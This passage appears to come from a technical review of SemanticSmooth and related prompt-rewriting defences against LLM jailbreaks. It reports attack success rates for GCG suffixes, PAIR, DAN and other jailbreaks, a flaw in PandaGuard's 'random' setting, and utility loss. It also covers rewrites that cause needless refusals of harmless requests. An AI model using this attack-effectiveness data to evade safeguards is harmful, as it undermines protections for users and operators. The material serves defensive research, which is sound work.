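Training makes an operation more likely for similar prompts if it earned +1 and less likely if it earned −1. Suppose the network had only two operations, each with a probability of 50%, and it drew the summary and earned +1. With a step size of 0.1 on the scores, the summary's score would rise by 0.05 and the other operation's would fall by 0.05, raising the probability of a summary to 52.5%. Ji and colleagues used Adam, a common method that adapts the size of each step, with a learning rate of 0.001.

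The small training set contained 50 jailbreaks with nonsense suffixes from GCG, 50 from PAIR, and 50 harmless instructions from InstFollow. According to the paper, these prompts differ from the ones in the evaluation, but that seems inconsistent with the evaluation results, which cover all 541 InstFollow instructions. If some instructions appear in both sets, the policy's InstFollow score may be slightly too high.

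For any single prompt, the expected reward is a weighted average of the seven operations' expected rewards, so mixing operations can never do better than using the best one every time. A perfectly trained policy would therefore always choose the same operation for a given prompt, and the ten copies would differ only in wording.

The reward also scores single rewrites, although the finished system takes a vote over several. Ji and colleagues chose this to make training more efficient, but it can favour the wrong operation. For example, operation A might make the target refuse 60% of the rewrites of every jailbreak, while operation B makes it refuse every rewrite of half the jailbreaks and 30% of the rewrites of the others, which is 65% on average. If the network cannot tell the two groups of jailbreaks apart, training will favour B. But in a vote over ten rewrites, with ties counted as refusals,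 A would stop 83% of the jailbreaks and B only 57.5%.

### What a good choice is worth

Vicuna's results give a rough estimate of how much there is to gain. With spelling correction, PAIR succeeded on 56.7% of requests, so the average score is 0.433 − 0.567 = −0.134. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table, using the success rate with summaries and the accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Rule | PAIR | OpenBookQA | Total |
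|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct the spelling | −0.134 | 0.492 | 0.358 |
| Choose either operation with equal probability | 0.166 | 0.402 | 0.568 |
| Always summarise | 0.466 | 0.312 | 0.778 |
| Summarise jailbreaks, correct the spelling of harmless prompts | 0.466 | 0.492 | 0.958 |

The totals are only illustrative, because these figures come from votes over ten copies, whereas the training reward scores single rewrites. In these totals, mixing the two operations at random does worse than always summarising. The perfect router does better than both because it chooses the operation based on whether each prompt is actually harmful.

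A real router makes mistakes. If it summarises a share a of the jailbreaks and a share b of the harmless prompts, the total is:

total = 0.358 + 0.6a − 0.18b

A router exceeds the 0.778 from always summarising only if the share of jailbreaks it misses is less than 0.3 times the share of harmless prompts it leaves unsummarised. For example, a router that leaves 90% of harmless prompts unsummarised must miss fewer than 27% of jailbreaks.

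The reward gives jailbreaks and harmless prompts equal weight, although jailbreaks are presumably much rarer in most traffic. On the figures above, spelling correction would be a better fixed choice than summary if jailbreaks carried less than about 23% of the weight. An operator would need to decide how many spoiled answers to ordinary users to accept for each attack blocked.

### Results for the three options

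The table compares the two sampling methods with summary, the fixed operation that did best against PAIR. All figures are percentages. Lower attack success rates and higher AlpacaEval win rates are better.

| Target model | Test | No defence | Uniform sampling | Policy sampling | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Nonsense suffix | 97.3 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 93.7 | 46.7 | 22.0 | 26.7 |
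| Vicuna | AlpacaEval | 86.9 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Nonsense suffix | 53.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 76.0 | 30.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | AlpacaEval | 94.8 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama-2 | Nonsense suffix | 91.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 83.3 | 47.3 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2 | AlpacaEval | 90.4 | 62.3 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

Uniform sampling performs roughly like the average of its parts. Averaging the seven single-operation results for Vicuna gives these figures:

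| Test on Vicuna | Average of the seven operations | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| PromptRS | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| PiQA | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| InstFollow | 36.9 | 30.7 |

This is expected for harmless prompts, because the user receives the answer to one randomly chosen copy. For jailbreaks, the vote could have moved the result away from the average, but it hardly did for PAIR and PromptRS. Variety among the copies therefore seems to add little protection by itself, and sampling uniformly gives up much of the benefit of the better operations.

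The InstFollow score is six points below the average, and the results for Llama-2 are odder. With uniform sampling, Llama-2 scores 62.3 on AlpacaEval, lower than with any of the seven operations alone, the worst of which scored 68.5. An average can't fall below the lowest score, and Ji and colleagues don't explain the result. The policy's lead over uniform sampling on Llama-2 may therefore be somewhat exaggerated.

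### Is the policy a hidden classifier?

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, plots the probabilities that the network learned for Vicuna. Ji and colleagues report that the network favoured summary and markdown formatting for jailbreaks, and spelling correction and past tense for harmless prompts. The probabilities had low entropy, meaning they were concentrated on a few operations. The network seems to have learned to rewrite heavily when a prompt looks like an attack and lightly when it doesn't, in effect classifying prompts as harmful or harmless.

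The policy may also have learned which operation works better against particular jailbreaks. A router that only separated harmful from harmless prompts, and summarised every harmful one, would let through 26.7% of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna, while the policy let through 22.0%. Across five attacks and three target models, attacks succeeded less often against the policy than against summary in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and equally often in the other.

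However, GPT-3.5 was the judge both in training and in these tests, so the policy may have learned choices that score well with GPT-3.5 in particular. The study's second scoring method has GPT-4 rate answers from 0 to 1. Under it, policy sampling kept a large advantage over uniform sampling, scoring 0.18 against uniform sampling's 0.40 for PAIR attacks on Vicuna. Compared with summary, it did better in five comparisons, the same in seven and worse in two. The evidence that the policy does more than sort harmful prompts from harmless ones is therefore weak.

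Even if the policy is only a classifier, its mistakes do less harm than those of a filter that blocks prompts. When the policy mistakes an ordinary request for an attack, the user usually gets an answer to a summary of the request instead of a refusal. In one of the paper's baselines, Vicuna itself flags harmful content and refuses whatever it flags. This baseline wrongly flagged 12.3% of the AlpacaEval prompts and had a win rate of 68.4%, compared with 84.4% for the policy.

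Ji and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, a classifier that sends suspicious prompts to summary and all others to spelling correction. If this matched the policy, the policy-gradient training would be unnecessary. Trying all seven operations on each of the 150 training prompts would take only 1,050 rewrites, or a few times that to allow for random variation. The results would show how often the best operation differs between two jailbreaks of the same kind, which limits how much any policy could gain by choosing among operations.

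Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoJailbreak*, built a defence with an explicit classifier. A language model first classifies prompts as harmless or harmful, and harmless ones go to the target model unchanged. Prompts with nonsense suffixes go to spelling correction and random token deletion. Harmful prompts in fluent prose go to summary and to a method that identifies the user's intention and rewrites the prompt accordingly. Each route produces two rewritten prompts and two answers. A filter removes harmful answers, and another model picks the better one.

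The complete system held most attack success rates to a few per cent or less, but it also includes the filter, so we can't tell how much the routing contributed. On GPT-4, one set of fluent attacks succeeded 80.2% of the time without a defence, 75.0% with spelling correction, 59.4% with summary and 25.0% with the intention-based rewrite. With the complete system, none succeeded. Since no rewrite alone came close to zero, the filter probably accounts for much of the reduction. Testing the routing without the filter would have shown how much each contributed. The main experiments also included no harmless prompts, so they do not show how often the classifier treats an ordinary request as an attack.

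Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed operation can be harmful. For jailbreaks written as instructions about how the model should behave, summarising the prompt raised the success rate from 24.5% to 51.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 4.3% to 39.9% on Llama-3. In the SemanticSmooth tests, however, summaries lowered the success of the hand-written DAN jailbreaks on every model. The studies used different prompts and rewriters, and only SemanticSmooth took a vote, so it is unclear why the results disagree. A policy trained on prompts like Lu and colleagues' could learn not to summarise them.

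Unlike Lu and colleagues' classifier, SemanticSmooth's policy also cannot leave the prompt unchanged. Even spelling correction lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score by five points. An eighth option, "no change", might avoid most of that loss, but a jailbreak that the policy misclassified as harmless would then reach the target model intact.

### Attacks that were not in training

Since the policy trained on GCG and PAIR jailbreaks, its results on those attacks could reflect familiarity. The other three attacks in the evaluation were absent from its training. On Vicuna, their success rates in per cent were:

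| Attack | Uniform sampling | Policy sampling | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRS | 47.3 | 28.7 | 32.0 |
| StrongReject | 22.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| DAN | 22.7 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

The policy kept its advantage over summary on attacks that were not in its training. Averaged over the three target models, the attack success rate was 1.8 points lower with the policy than with summary on the attacks used in training, and 2.5 points lower on the others. In the 2024 version, the unfamiliar attack was AutoDAN, which refines hand-written jailbreaks automatically. The policy favoured summary and formatting for those prompts too. It also maintained its utility on AlpacaEval, OpenBookQA and PiQA, none of which were in the training set.

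These attacks take a new form, but their requests probably cover the same subjects as the training jailbreaks, such as malware, weapons and fraud. A sentence encoder represents meaning, so the network could detect the forbidden subject without recognising the attack. A harder test would use harmless prompts on alarming subjects, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless requests alongside its 100 harmful ones, but Ji and colleagues used only the harmful half. If the policy summarised most of the harmless requests, that would show it was reacting to the subject rather than to harmful intent.

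Another hard test is to leave whole categories of harm out of training. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) did this for routers that choose which of several language models should answer a request. In 82% to 91% of cases, the router sent every request from the unfamiliar categories to the same model that a fixed rule would have used. A router that chooses rewriting operations might similarly fall back on one operation for unfamiliar kinds of harm, but nobody seems to have tested this.

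Bhatti and Vaddina also found that the comparison depends on how researchers pick the fixed rule. Choosing the best fixed model after seeing the test results gives it an advantage that no operator could have. With unfamiliar categories, this lowered its rate of harmful answers by 4 to 11 percentage points. The comparison with summary above has the same bias, because summary is the operation that did best against PAIR in the tests. The bias favours summary, so it cannot explain the policy's lead.

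### Which differences exceed noise?

On AlpacaEval, Vicuna scored 84.4% with the policy and 81.9% with spelling correction, the best fixed operation on that test. The 2.5-point difference is five prompts out of 200. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way.

Both systems answered the same 200 prompts, so they can be compared prompt by prompt, which is a more sensitive test. At best, the policy won five comparisons that spelling correction lost, and lost none that spelling correction won. If each of the five was equally likely to favour either system, all five would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence would be weaker if the policy also lost some comparisons that spelling correction won and offset them with extra wins. The 2.5-point difference is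 therefore not distinguishable from noise.

The trained policy scored higher than spelling correction in all 12 comparisons across four utility tests and three target models. The comparisons are not independent, because the models answered the same questions, but a small real advantage is plausible. Ji and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between repeated training runs, and that variation could be considerable with only 150 training prompts.

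The policy matches spelling correction on utility and is much safer, so the case for it doesn't depend on this small lead. The table below gives the policy's advantage on Vicuna in percentage points, with approximate 95% margins of error that treat the results as separate samples.

| Policy sampling compared with | Fewer PAIR successes | Higher AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 24.7 ± 10 | 16.2 ± 8 |
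| Spelling correction only | 34.7 ± 10 | 2.5 ± 7 |
| Summary only | 4.7 ± 10 | 21.3 ± 8 |

Policy sampling clearly beats uniform sampling on both measures. It clearly beats each fixed operation on one measure and is about equal on the other. All the attacks here were transfer attacks, and an adaptive attacker could also look for wording that makes the policy choose a mild operation.

### A "random" setting that keeps its first draw

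Other researchers may test uniform sampling with an existing software package. *PandaGuard* (2025) presents an open framework with 19 attacks and 12 defences, which its developers used to test 49 models. The "random" setting in its version of semantic smoothing appears to contain a mistake.

In PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm*, a variable that starts as "random" controls the choice of operation. For the first copy of a prompt, the program draws one of six operations and overwrites "random" with the result. Because the variable is no longer "random", every later copy gets the same operation, as does every later prompt that the same defence object handles. Storing the draw in a temporary variable would fix this.

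With this mistake, a test of "random" rewriting uses one fixed operation, which the program picked by chance. In SemanticSmooth's results for PAIR on Vicuna, the figures for PandaGuard's six operations range from 26.7% with summary to 56.7% with spelling correction, so two runs of the same experiment could give very different results. If the program creates a new defence object for each prompt, the operation will vary between prompts, but all copies of a prompt will still get the same operation.

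The program has a second fault when it processes several copies in a batch. It duplicates the list of messages but not the messages themselves, so each new rewrite overwrites the previous one. By the time the target model runs, every copy in the batch contains the last rewrite. The default batch size of one avoids this problem.

PandaGuard also differs from the published method by design, leaving out markdown formatting, making three copies instead of ten, and using no trained policy. It counts an answer as a refusal if any of 13 phrases appears anywhere in it. One of these is "As an", so a harmful answer containing "As an example" would count as a refusal. Results from this code are weak evidence about SemanticSmooth as Ji and colleagues describe it. PandaGuard's own published comparison covered 9 of the 12 defences, according to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, so the mistake affects that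 comparison only if semantic smoothing was among the nine and ran with the "random" setting.

### Other ways to learn the choice

A defence can also learn one rule in advance and apply it to every prompt. *AlcaTRAz* does this with genetic programming, which repeatedly selects the best candidate rules, then combines and alters them. Each rule inserts punctuation marks at certain relative positions in the prompt. The search scored 50 candidates on 230 training prompts in each of 105 generations, which required about 1.2 million answers from the target model.

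The AlcaTRAz objective rewards less harmful answers and penalises longer prompts but, unlike the SemanticSmooth reward, has no term for harmless requests. Even so, the learned rule lowered the average score on short, simple questions only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. The average harmfulness of answers to attacks fell from 6.65 to 4.48, but 26.9% of those answers still scored at least 8. AlcaTRAz acknowledges that it does not show learning to be necessary, because it does not compare the learned rule with randomly placed punctuation. SemanticSmooth provides stronger evidence for learning, partly because it compares its learned policy with uniform sampling.

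*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* selects combinations of defences by their benchmark results and uses the same combination for all prompts. It tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found no single best defence. This result supports using more than one defence but does not show that choosing defences separately for each prompt would help.

*SafeRoute* (2025) chooses separately for each input, but between a small and a large safety classifier instead of between rewrites. Its trained router used the large one most often for persuasive prompts and much less often for nonsense suffixes. A rewriting defence could save time with a similar router, making one quick rewrite of a prompt with a nonsense suffix and ten summaries of suspicious prose.

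No later defence seems to choose rewriting operations with a bandit algorithm, which keeps learning from the results of its own choices while in use. SemanticSmooth's training has the form of a bandit problem, since the network makes one choice and receives one reward, but the network stops learning after training. Continued learning could help the network adjust to new attacks, but it would require reliable labels for live prompts. An attacker could also try to mislead the network by sending many prompts designed to make a weak operation look successful.

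## How much of an ordinary request is lost in the rewrite?

All seven rewriting operations in SemanticSmooth lowered the target models' scores on harmless tasks, by anywhere from almost nothing to about half, depending on the operation and the task. Requests that specify exact wording, a set format or a list of options seem to suffer most. Stronger rewriters have not clearly solved this. Models tested in 2026 still changed the meaning of sentences they paraphrased, and larger models did not consistently preserve it better.

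### Three ways to measure semantic drift

Semantic drift covers anything that a rewrite loses, adds or alters. One way to measure it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b, the usual score is:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction. It takes little computation, but it reflects the subject of a text more than the details. "End the poem with the word rain" and "Do not end the poem with the word rain" would probably score as very similar. *PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-written text, tracks drift over up to ten paraphrases, partly by measuring how far the average embedding of a whole collection moves. This average can hide changes in individual texts, because it hardly moves if some drift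 in one direction and others in the opposite one.

Another method checks entailment. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Suppose a rewriter shortens "Write a four-line poem about autumn" to "Write a poem about autumn". The original entails the short version, so the rewriter has added nothing. The short version does not entail the original, so the rewriter has dropped something. Checking both directions detects additions and losses separately. However, the models that judge entailment learn mainly from statements, and a command is neither true nor false. The check also doesn't measure how much a missing detail matters to the user.

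The third method compares task scores for the original and rewritten prompts. This measures what an operator cares about most, but it detects a loss only if the test checks for it. A score can also fall when the meaning is intact. In tests by Jain and colleagues, retokenisation, which leaves the text unchanged, lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 54.4% to 47.6%.

### A film review and a poem

Ji and colleagues print all seven rewrites of a harmless InstFollow request. The user wants a detailed review of the film *The Social Network*, written in English and entirely in lower case.

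| Rewriting operation | What changed |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "English" lost its capital letter |
| Past tense | "Write" became "Wrote" |
| Synonyms | The detailed review became a comprehensive critique |
| Translation | The request is in French, with both conditions intact |
| Summary | The demand for English disappeared |
| Paraphrase | The review became a critique, with both conditions intact |
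| Markdown formatting | Both conditions moved under a heading |

The spelling corrector introduced a mistake into a correct sentence, but the damage to the answer may be slight. All seven versions keep the instruction to use lower case, a model can infer what "Wrote a detailed review" means, and Vicuna would normally answer an English prompt in English anyway. An entailment check should detect that the instruction to use English is missing, while a task score might not change.

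A second InstFollow request shows more serious losses. It asks for a poem about missed classes, with four labelled sections and an exact closing question about getting money back. Synonym replacement and GPT-3.5's single paraphrase both reworded the closing question, so neither poem ended as the user had asked. Summary and markdown formatting kept the question but dropped the instruction to label the sections, and Vicuna's poems then had no labels. Vicuna's own paraphrase kept both conditions, so paraphrasing can preserve or spoil a request depending on the rewriter and its instruction.

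### The loss for each operation

The table gives scores in per cent for SemanticSmooth with ten copies and a vote. The first four columns are for Vicuna.

| Rewriting operation | InstFollow | AlpacaEval | OpenBookQA | PiQA | InstFollow, GPT-3.5 | PiQA, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 81.2 |
| Spelling correction | 42.9 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 53.8 | 76.7 |
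| Past tense | 42.0 | 79.9 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 74.8 |
| Synonyms | 37.8 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 63.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase | 40.7 | 76.0 | 70.2 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 69.5 |
| Markdown formatting | 35.8 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| Translation | 30.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 54.8 | 41.7 | 68.4 |
| Summary | 29.1 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 53.4 |

On InstFollow, summary and translation lowered both models' scores the most. With summary, Vicuna's score fell by 17.7 points, or about 96 of the 541 instructions. When the rewriter shortens a prompt, it can drop a condition such as "label each section" that looks like a minor detail. Translation can lose required words even when it is accurate. In the autumn request, for example, the required last word "rain" became "pluie", and a model that answers in English has to work out which English word the user wanted.

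Spelling correction also lowered scores on InstFollow, although these prompts presumably contain few errors. Vicuna lost 3.9 points, within the margin of error of about 6 points for separate samples, but GPT-3.5 lost 10.5 points, well outside it. Ji and colleagues do not explain the difference between the models.

GPT-3.5's score on PiQA falls from 81.2% to 41.8% after markdown formatting, the steepest drop in the table. Each PiQA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and missing information alone can't explain a score below that. Either many of the answers must have been unusable, or the rewrites must have pointed the model towards the wrong option. If the model always failed on prompts damaged by formatting and did as well as before on the rest, formatting would have damaged 49% of the prompts (1 − 41.8 ÷ 81.2). The formatting instruction suggests headings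 for the task, requirements and constraints but none for answer options, so the rewriter may have merged or dropped the options.

Llama-2 usually lost more than the other two models. With spelling correction, its InstFollow score fell from 44.7% to 29.7%, almost four times Vicuna's loss. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Llama-2's trouble following the rewriting instructions. If that were the whole explanation, Llama-2 should have scored higher when a better rewriter, GPT-3.5, paraphrased the prompts. With one GPT-3.5 paraphrase, it did score higher on AlpacaEval than with ten of its own (80.4% against 75.9%), but it scored lower on OpenBookQA (50.8% against 55.8%) and PiQA (27.8% against 39.8%). The instructions and the number of paraphrases also differed, so the comparison weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

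### One paraphrase and no vote

Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing each prompt once lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. They suspect that part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5, which wrote the paraphrases, sometimes answered the prompt instead, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Their limit of 100 tokens, roughly 75 English words, could also have cut off longer requests. They expected a greater loss for prompts that teach a task through worked examples, where a paraphrase might disturb the pattern the model has to copy.

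When Ji and colleagues ran the same defence, the loss in accuracy depended heavily on which model answered the paraphrased request. On PiQA, accuracy fell by 9.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 33.6 points for Vicuna. GPT-3.5 still answered 71.4% of the questions correctly, so most paraphrases must have contained enough information. The form of the paraphrases probably lowered Vicuna's accuracy more than missing content did.

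In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the target model itself paraphrases the prompt. In the table below, IFEval is the same test as InstFollow. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Each cell gives the percentage score without the defence, then with it.

| Target model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, health | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
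|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 → 18 | 81 → 64 | 53 → 12 | 48 → 22 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 → 19 | 55 → 32 | 42 → 8 | 26 → 11 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54 → 19 | 80 → 65 | 49 → 29 | 56 → 27 |

Llama-3.1 lost about three quarters of its IFEval score but only a fifth of its GSM8K score. Rewording an arithmetic problem does not change its answer if the numbers and the question stay the same, but an instruction about form may depend on a single phrase. Two of the models did little better than guessing on the health questions, which again suggests that paraphrasing damages lists of options.

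These losses are much larger than the 6.1 points that Vicuna lost on the same test with SemanticSmooth's paraphrases. SemanticSmooth's instruction not to omit any sentence may explain much of the difference. The two studies also got different results for random character changes. Ji and colleagues found that SmoothLLM's swaps cut Vicuna's InstFollow score to 18.7%, far below its score with any of the seven rewriting operations. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 still scored 65% on IFEval with SmoothLLM. Operators should therefore measure the loss on their own system instead of relying on a published ranking.

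### Requests that a rewrite can ruin

Some requests depend on exactly the feature that an operation changes. The examples below are illustrations.

| Kind of request | Original | Operation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | End the card with "See you in spring." | Synonyms | End the card with "Meet you in springtime." |
| Code | Why is the variable `adress` undefined? | Spelling correction | Why is the variable `address` undefined? |
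| Quotation | Who wrote "Hope is the thing with feathers"? | Paraphrase | Who compared hope to a bird? |
| Multiple choice | Which melts first: A, butter; B, iron; C, glass? | Summary | Which material melts first? |
| Deliberate misspelling | Is "accomodate" spelled correctly? | Spelling correction | Is "accommodate" spelled correctly? |
| Tense | Which tense is "she sings"? | Past tense | Which tense was "she sang"? |
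| Translation | Is "good evening" one word or two in French? | Translation | « Bonsoir » s'écrit-il en un mot ou deux ? |
| Earlier turn | Make the second one shorter. | Paraphrase | Shorten the second paragraph. |

The evidence is strongest for exact wording, formats and multiple choice, because the test sets cover them directly. The other rows are inferred from what the operations do. None of SemanticSmooth's four tests measures code or conversations separately. The rewriting instructions that Ji and colleagues print contain only the current prompt, not earlier turns. A rewriter that receives "Make the second one shorter" therefore has no information about whether "the second one" is a paragraph, a poem or a name. It may keep the vague wording, which is harmless, or replace it with a guess.

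The damage can be hard for the user to detect. In the code example, the target model would search for a fault that the rewriter had already removed.

### Harmless requests that draw a refusal

A rewrite can also make an innocent prompt look harmful. Replacing words with synonyms might turn "How do I kill a frozen program?" into a question about destroying software. A summary of a parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might leave out the part about keeping children safe. The blunter wording that Yung and colleagues got from round-trip translation could also increase mistaken refusals.

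Small changes of wording can matter because models refuse inconsistently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines cases where a model accepts a safe request but refuses another version with nearly the same meaning. It points out that evaluations of defences usually report overall averages and don't check whether a defence makes these contradictions more common.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of a rewrite. They tested six models on ordinary user questions and on XSTest, a collection that includes safe prompts with alarming words. Self-paraphrase raised the average rate of full refusals on ordinary questions from 2.1% to 4.2%. The published rates fit about 254 prompts per model, not the 1,000 the paper describes, so the totals across all six models would be 31 and 64 refusals. On ordinary questions, self-paraphrase reduced refusals only in comparison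 with stricter defences, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as minimising them.

On the safe XSTest prompts, the average stayed at 4.5%, with increases for three models and decreases for the other three. Paraphrasing may have softened the alarming words in some prompts and sharpened them in others. On the harmful half of XSTest, self-paraphrase made five of the six models more likely to comply, which is some evidence of softening.

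Ordinary utility tests can miss mistaken refusals almost entirely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) evaluated two defences that add protective text to the prompt. Each caused refusals in fewer than 1% of cases on tests of science, mathematics and programming, but they raised the refusal rate on XSTest, which checks for mistaken refusals, by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. Neither defence rewrites the user's words, but a rewriting defence also needs a test for mistaken refusals, which SemanticSmooth's evaluation doesn't include.

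Most of the harm from paraphrasing may still come from wrong answers, since a refusal at least shows the user that something has gone wrong and a wrong answer may not. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested three models on tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the material they were processing. With paraphrasing alone, none of the failures on any of the three models was a refusal. For the Llama model, failures fell from 45 without the defence to 23 with it. Of the original 45, 39 were refusals and 6 were wrong answers, while all 23 failures with paraphrasing were wrong or confused answers.

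### Do stronger rewriters keep more of the meaning?

No published study seems to have repeated SemanticSmooth's utility tests with a recent rewriter, but research on ordinary rewriting gives some idea of what to expect.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models preserve how certain a text sounds when they paraphrase it. The models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, in both orders, and judged which sounded more certain. The study compared the texts directly because older scoring models, which rate each text separately, missed many of the shifts.

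Five widely used models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific findings and 24.3% to 38.3% of the medical sentences. Most of the models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it. In a prompt, such a change can alter the question. If a user pastes in a report that says a shadow "may" indicate lung disease and asks what to do next, a rewrite that states the disease as a fact may lead the model to answer as if the disease had been diagnosed.

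The exact percentages are uncertain because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 people, agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average judgement better than a typical individual did, so its judgements are reasonable but not precise.

Larger models had no consistent advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29.1% of the medical sentences, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4%. GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%, fewer than its smallest version (25.8%) but more than the middle one (11.1%). Distortion increased when Belem and colleagues made the output less random by having the models always choose the most probable next token.

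Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, looked at changes that nobody had requested. They asked models to alter some features of a text, such as its reading difficulty, while leaving others, such as its formality, alone. They treated each feature as a dimension and calculated:

side effects = movement at right angles to the requested change ÷ total movement

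If a rewrite makes a text harder to read by 0.3, as requested, but also more formal by 0.4, the total movement is 0.5 and the side-effect score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median score, 0.718. Larger and newer models were better at judging how far to go in the requested direction but hardly reduced the side effects. These results concern style rather than meaning, so they do not show that the rewrites lost conditions. They suggest that a rewriter told to change one thing will often change others.

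Some losses come from the operation itself, so a better rewriter can't avoid them. An instruction to put all verbs in the past tense requires changing "Write" to "Wrote", and a short summary has to omit something. A stronger model should still make fewer of the errors that Ji and colleagues attribute to Llama-2.

### When a system rewrites its own rewrites

SemanticSmooth makes each of its ten copies from the original prompt, so errors in one do not affect the others. Errors can build up in a chain of translations, or in a chat system that rewrites the whole conversation again at every turn.

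How quickly repeated paraphrasing changes a text depends on the text and the models. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the lost similarity came from the first paraphrase, and most models made only slight changes after that. Qwen2.5-72B preserved meaning best. Results were less stable in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), where models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents. Both wording and meaning moved away from the originals quickly, and similarity fell most steeply when three different models took part, particularly after 100 rounds. A defence would never need that many rounds, but the result is a reason for caution about passing a prompt through several rewriters.

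Belem and colleagues found both patterns in one study. In scientific findings, most changes in certainty appeared after the first paraphrase. In medical sentences, the changes kept accumulating, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The medical sentences contained about three times as many words such as "may" and "suggests", so the model had more chances to drop one.

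Repeated translation can settle sooner than repeated rephrasing. In examples from *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini translated sentences from English to French and back until the text stopped changing or alternated between almost identical versions. Some chains of rephrasing also entered a short cycle, but others kept changing. A stable result can still be unfaithful, because if the first round drops a condition, later rounds can reproduce the shortened request exactly.

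### Ways to limit the loss

The simplest remedy is to rewrite fewer prompts. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm leads to a paraphrase instead of a refusal. Their perplexity filter, which checks short stretches of the prompt for improbable text, caught all the nonsense suffixes but also flagged about 9% of harmless AlpacaEval prompts on average. If flagged prompts lose as much as others, a 10% loss across all traffic would shrink to about 0.9%. The real figure could be higher, because the filter probably flags unusual material such as code, which a paraphrase can easily damage. Reframing attacks are also fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter, so they would reach the target model unchanged. SemanticSmooth's trained policy avoids this weakness by choosing the operation based on the prompt's meaning, and it kept utility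 close to that of spelling correction.

A system can also check each rewrite before using it. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does this when it rewrites the model's answers to mislead automated attackers. Its Semantic Gate rejects a rewrite unless the rewrite and the original answer entail each other. The defence preserved performance on harmless benchmarks, although the gate was only one part of it.

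If such a gate were applied strictly to prompts, it would reject the rewrites that protect the target model, because those rewrites lose content. A good summary of a reframing attack removes the story, and a good paraphrase of a suffix attack may remove the suffix. If the system then used the original prompt instead, the attack would reach the model. A gate fits spelling correction better, since a corrected prompt should mean the same as the original. For summaries, the gate could check only that the rewrite adds nothing, but then it would not detect missing conditions.

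Better instructions help a little. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty, the share of distorted scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Chang and colleagues found that telling a model not to change anything else did not eliminate side effects.

Generating several rewrites and choosing the best one worked better in their tests. With four attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters had a median side-effect score of 0.673, better than any model achieved with a single attempt. Further attempts brought small gains. SemanticSmooth could return the answer to the copy closest in meaning to the original, instead of a random answer from the majority, without generating any more rewrites. The vote would still decide whether to refuse. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would need a measure of drift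 that detects changes to small conditions.

Another option is for a program to replace each quotation or block of code with a placeholder, have the model rewrite the rest, and then restore the original text. The poem about missed classes suggests this could help, because the translation left the closing question in English, word for word, and Vicuna's poem ended correctly. That is only one example, and there seems to be no published test of placeholders in a rewriting defence. An attacker could also put a suffix or a whole story inside quotation marks, so the system would need to limit how much text it protects or check that text separately.

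## Does rewriting still work when the harm lies in the meaning, or when the attacker expects it?
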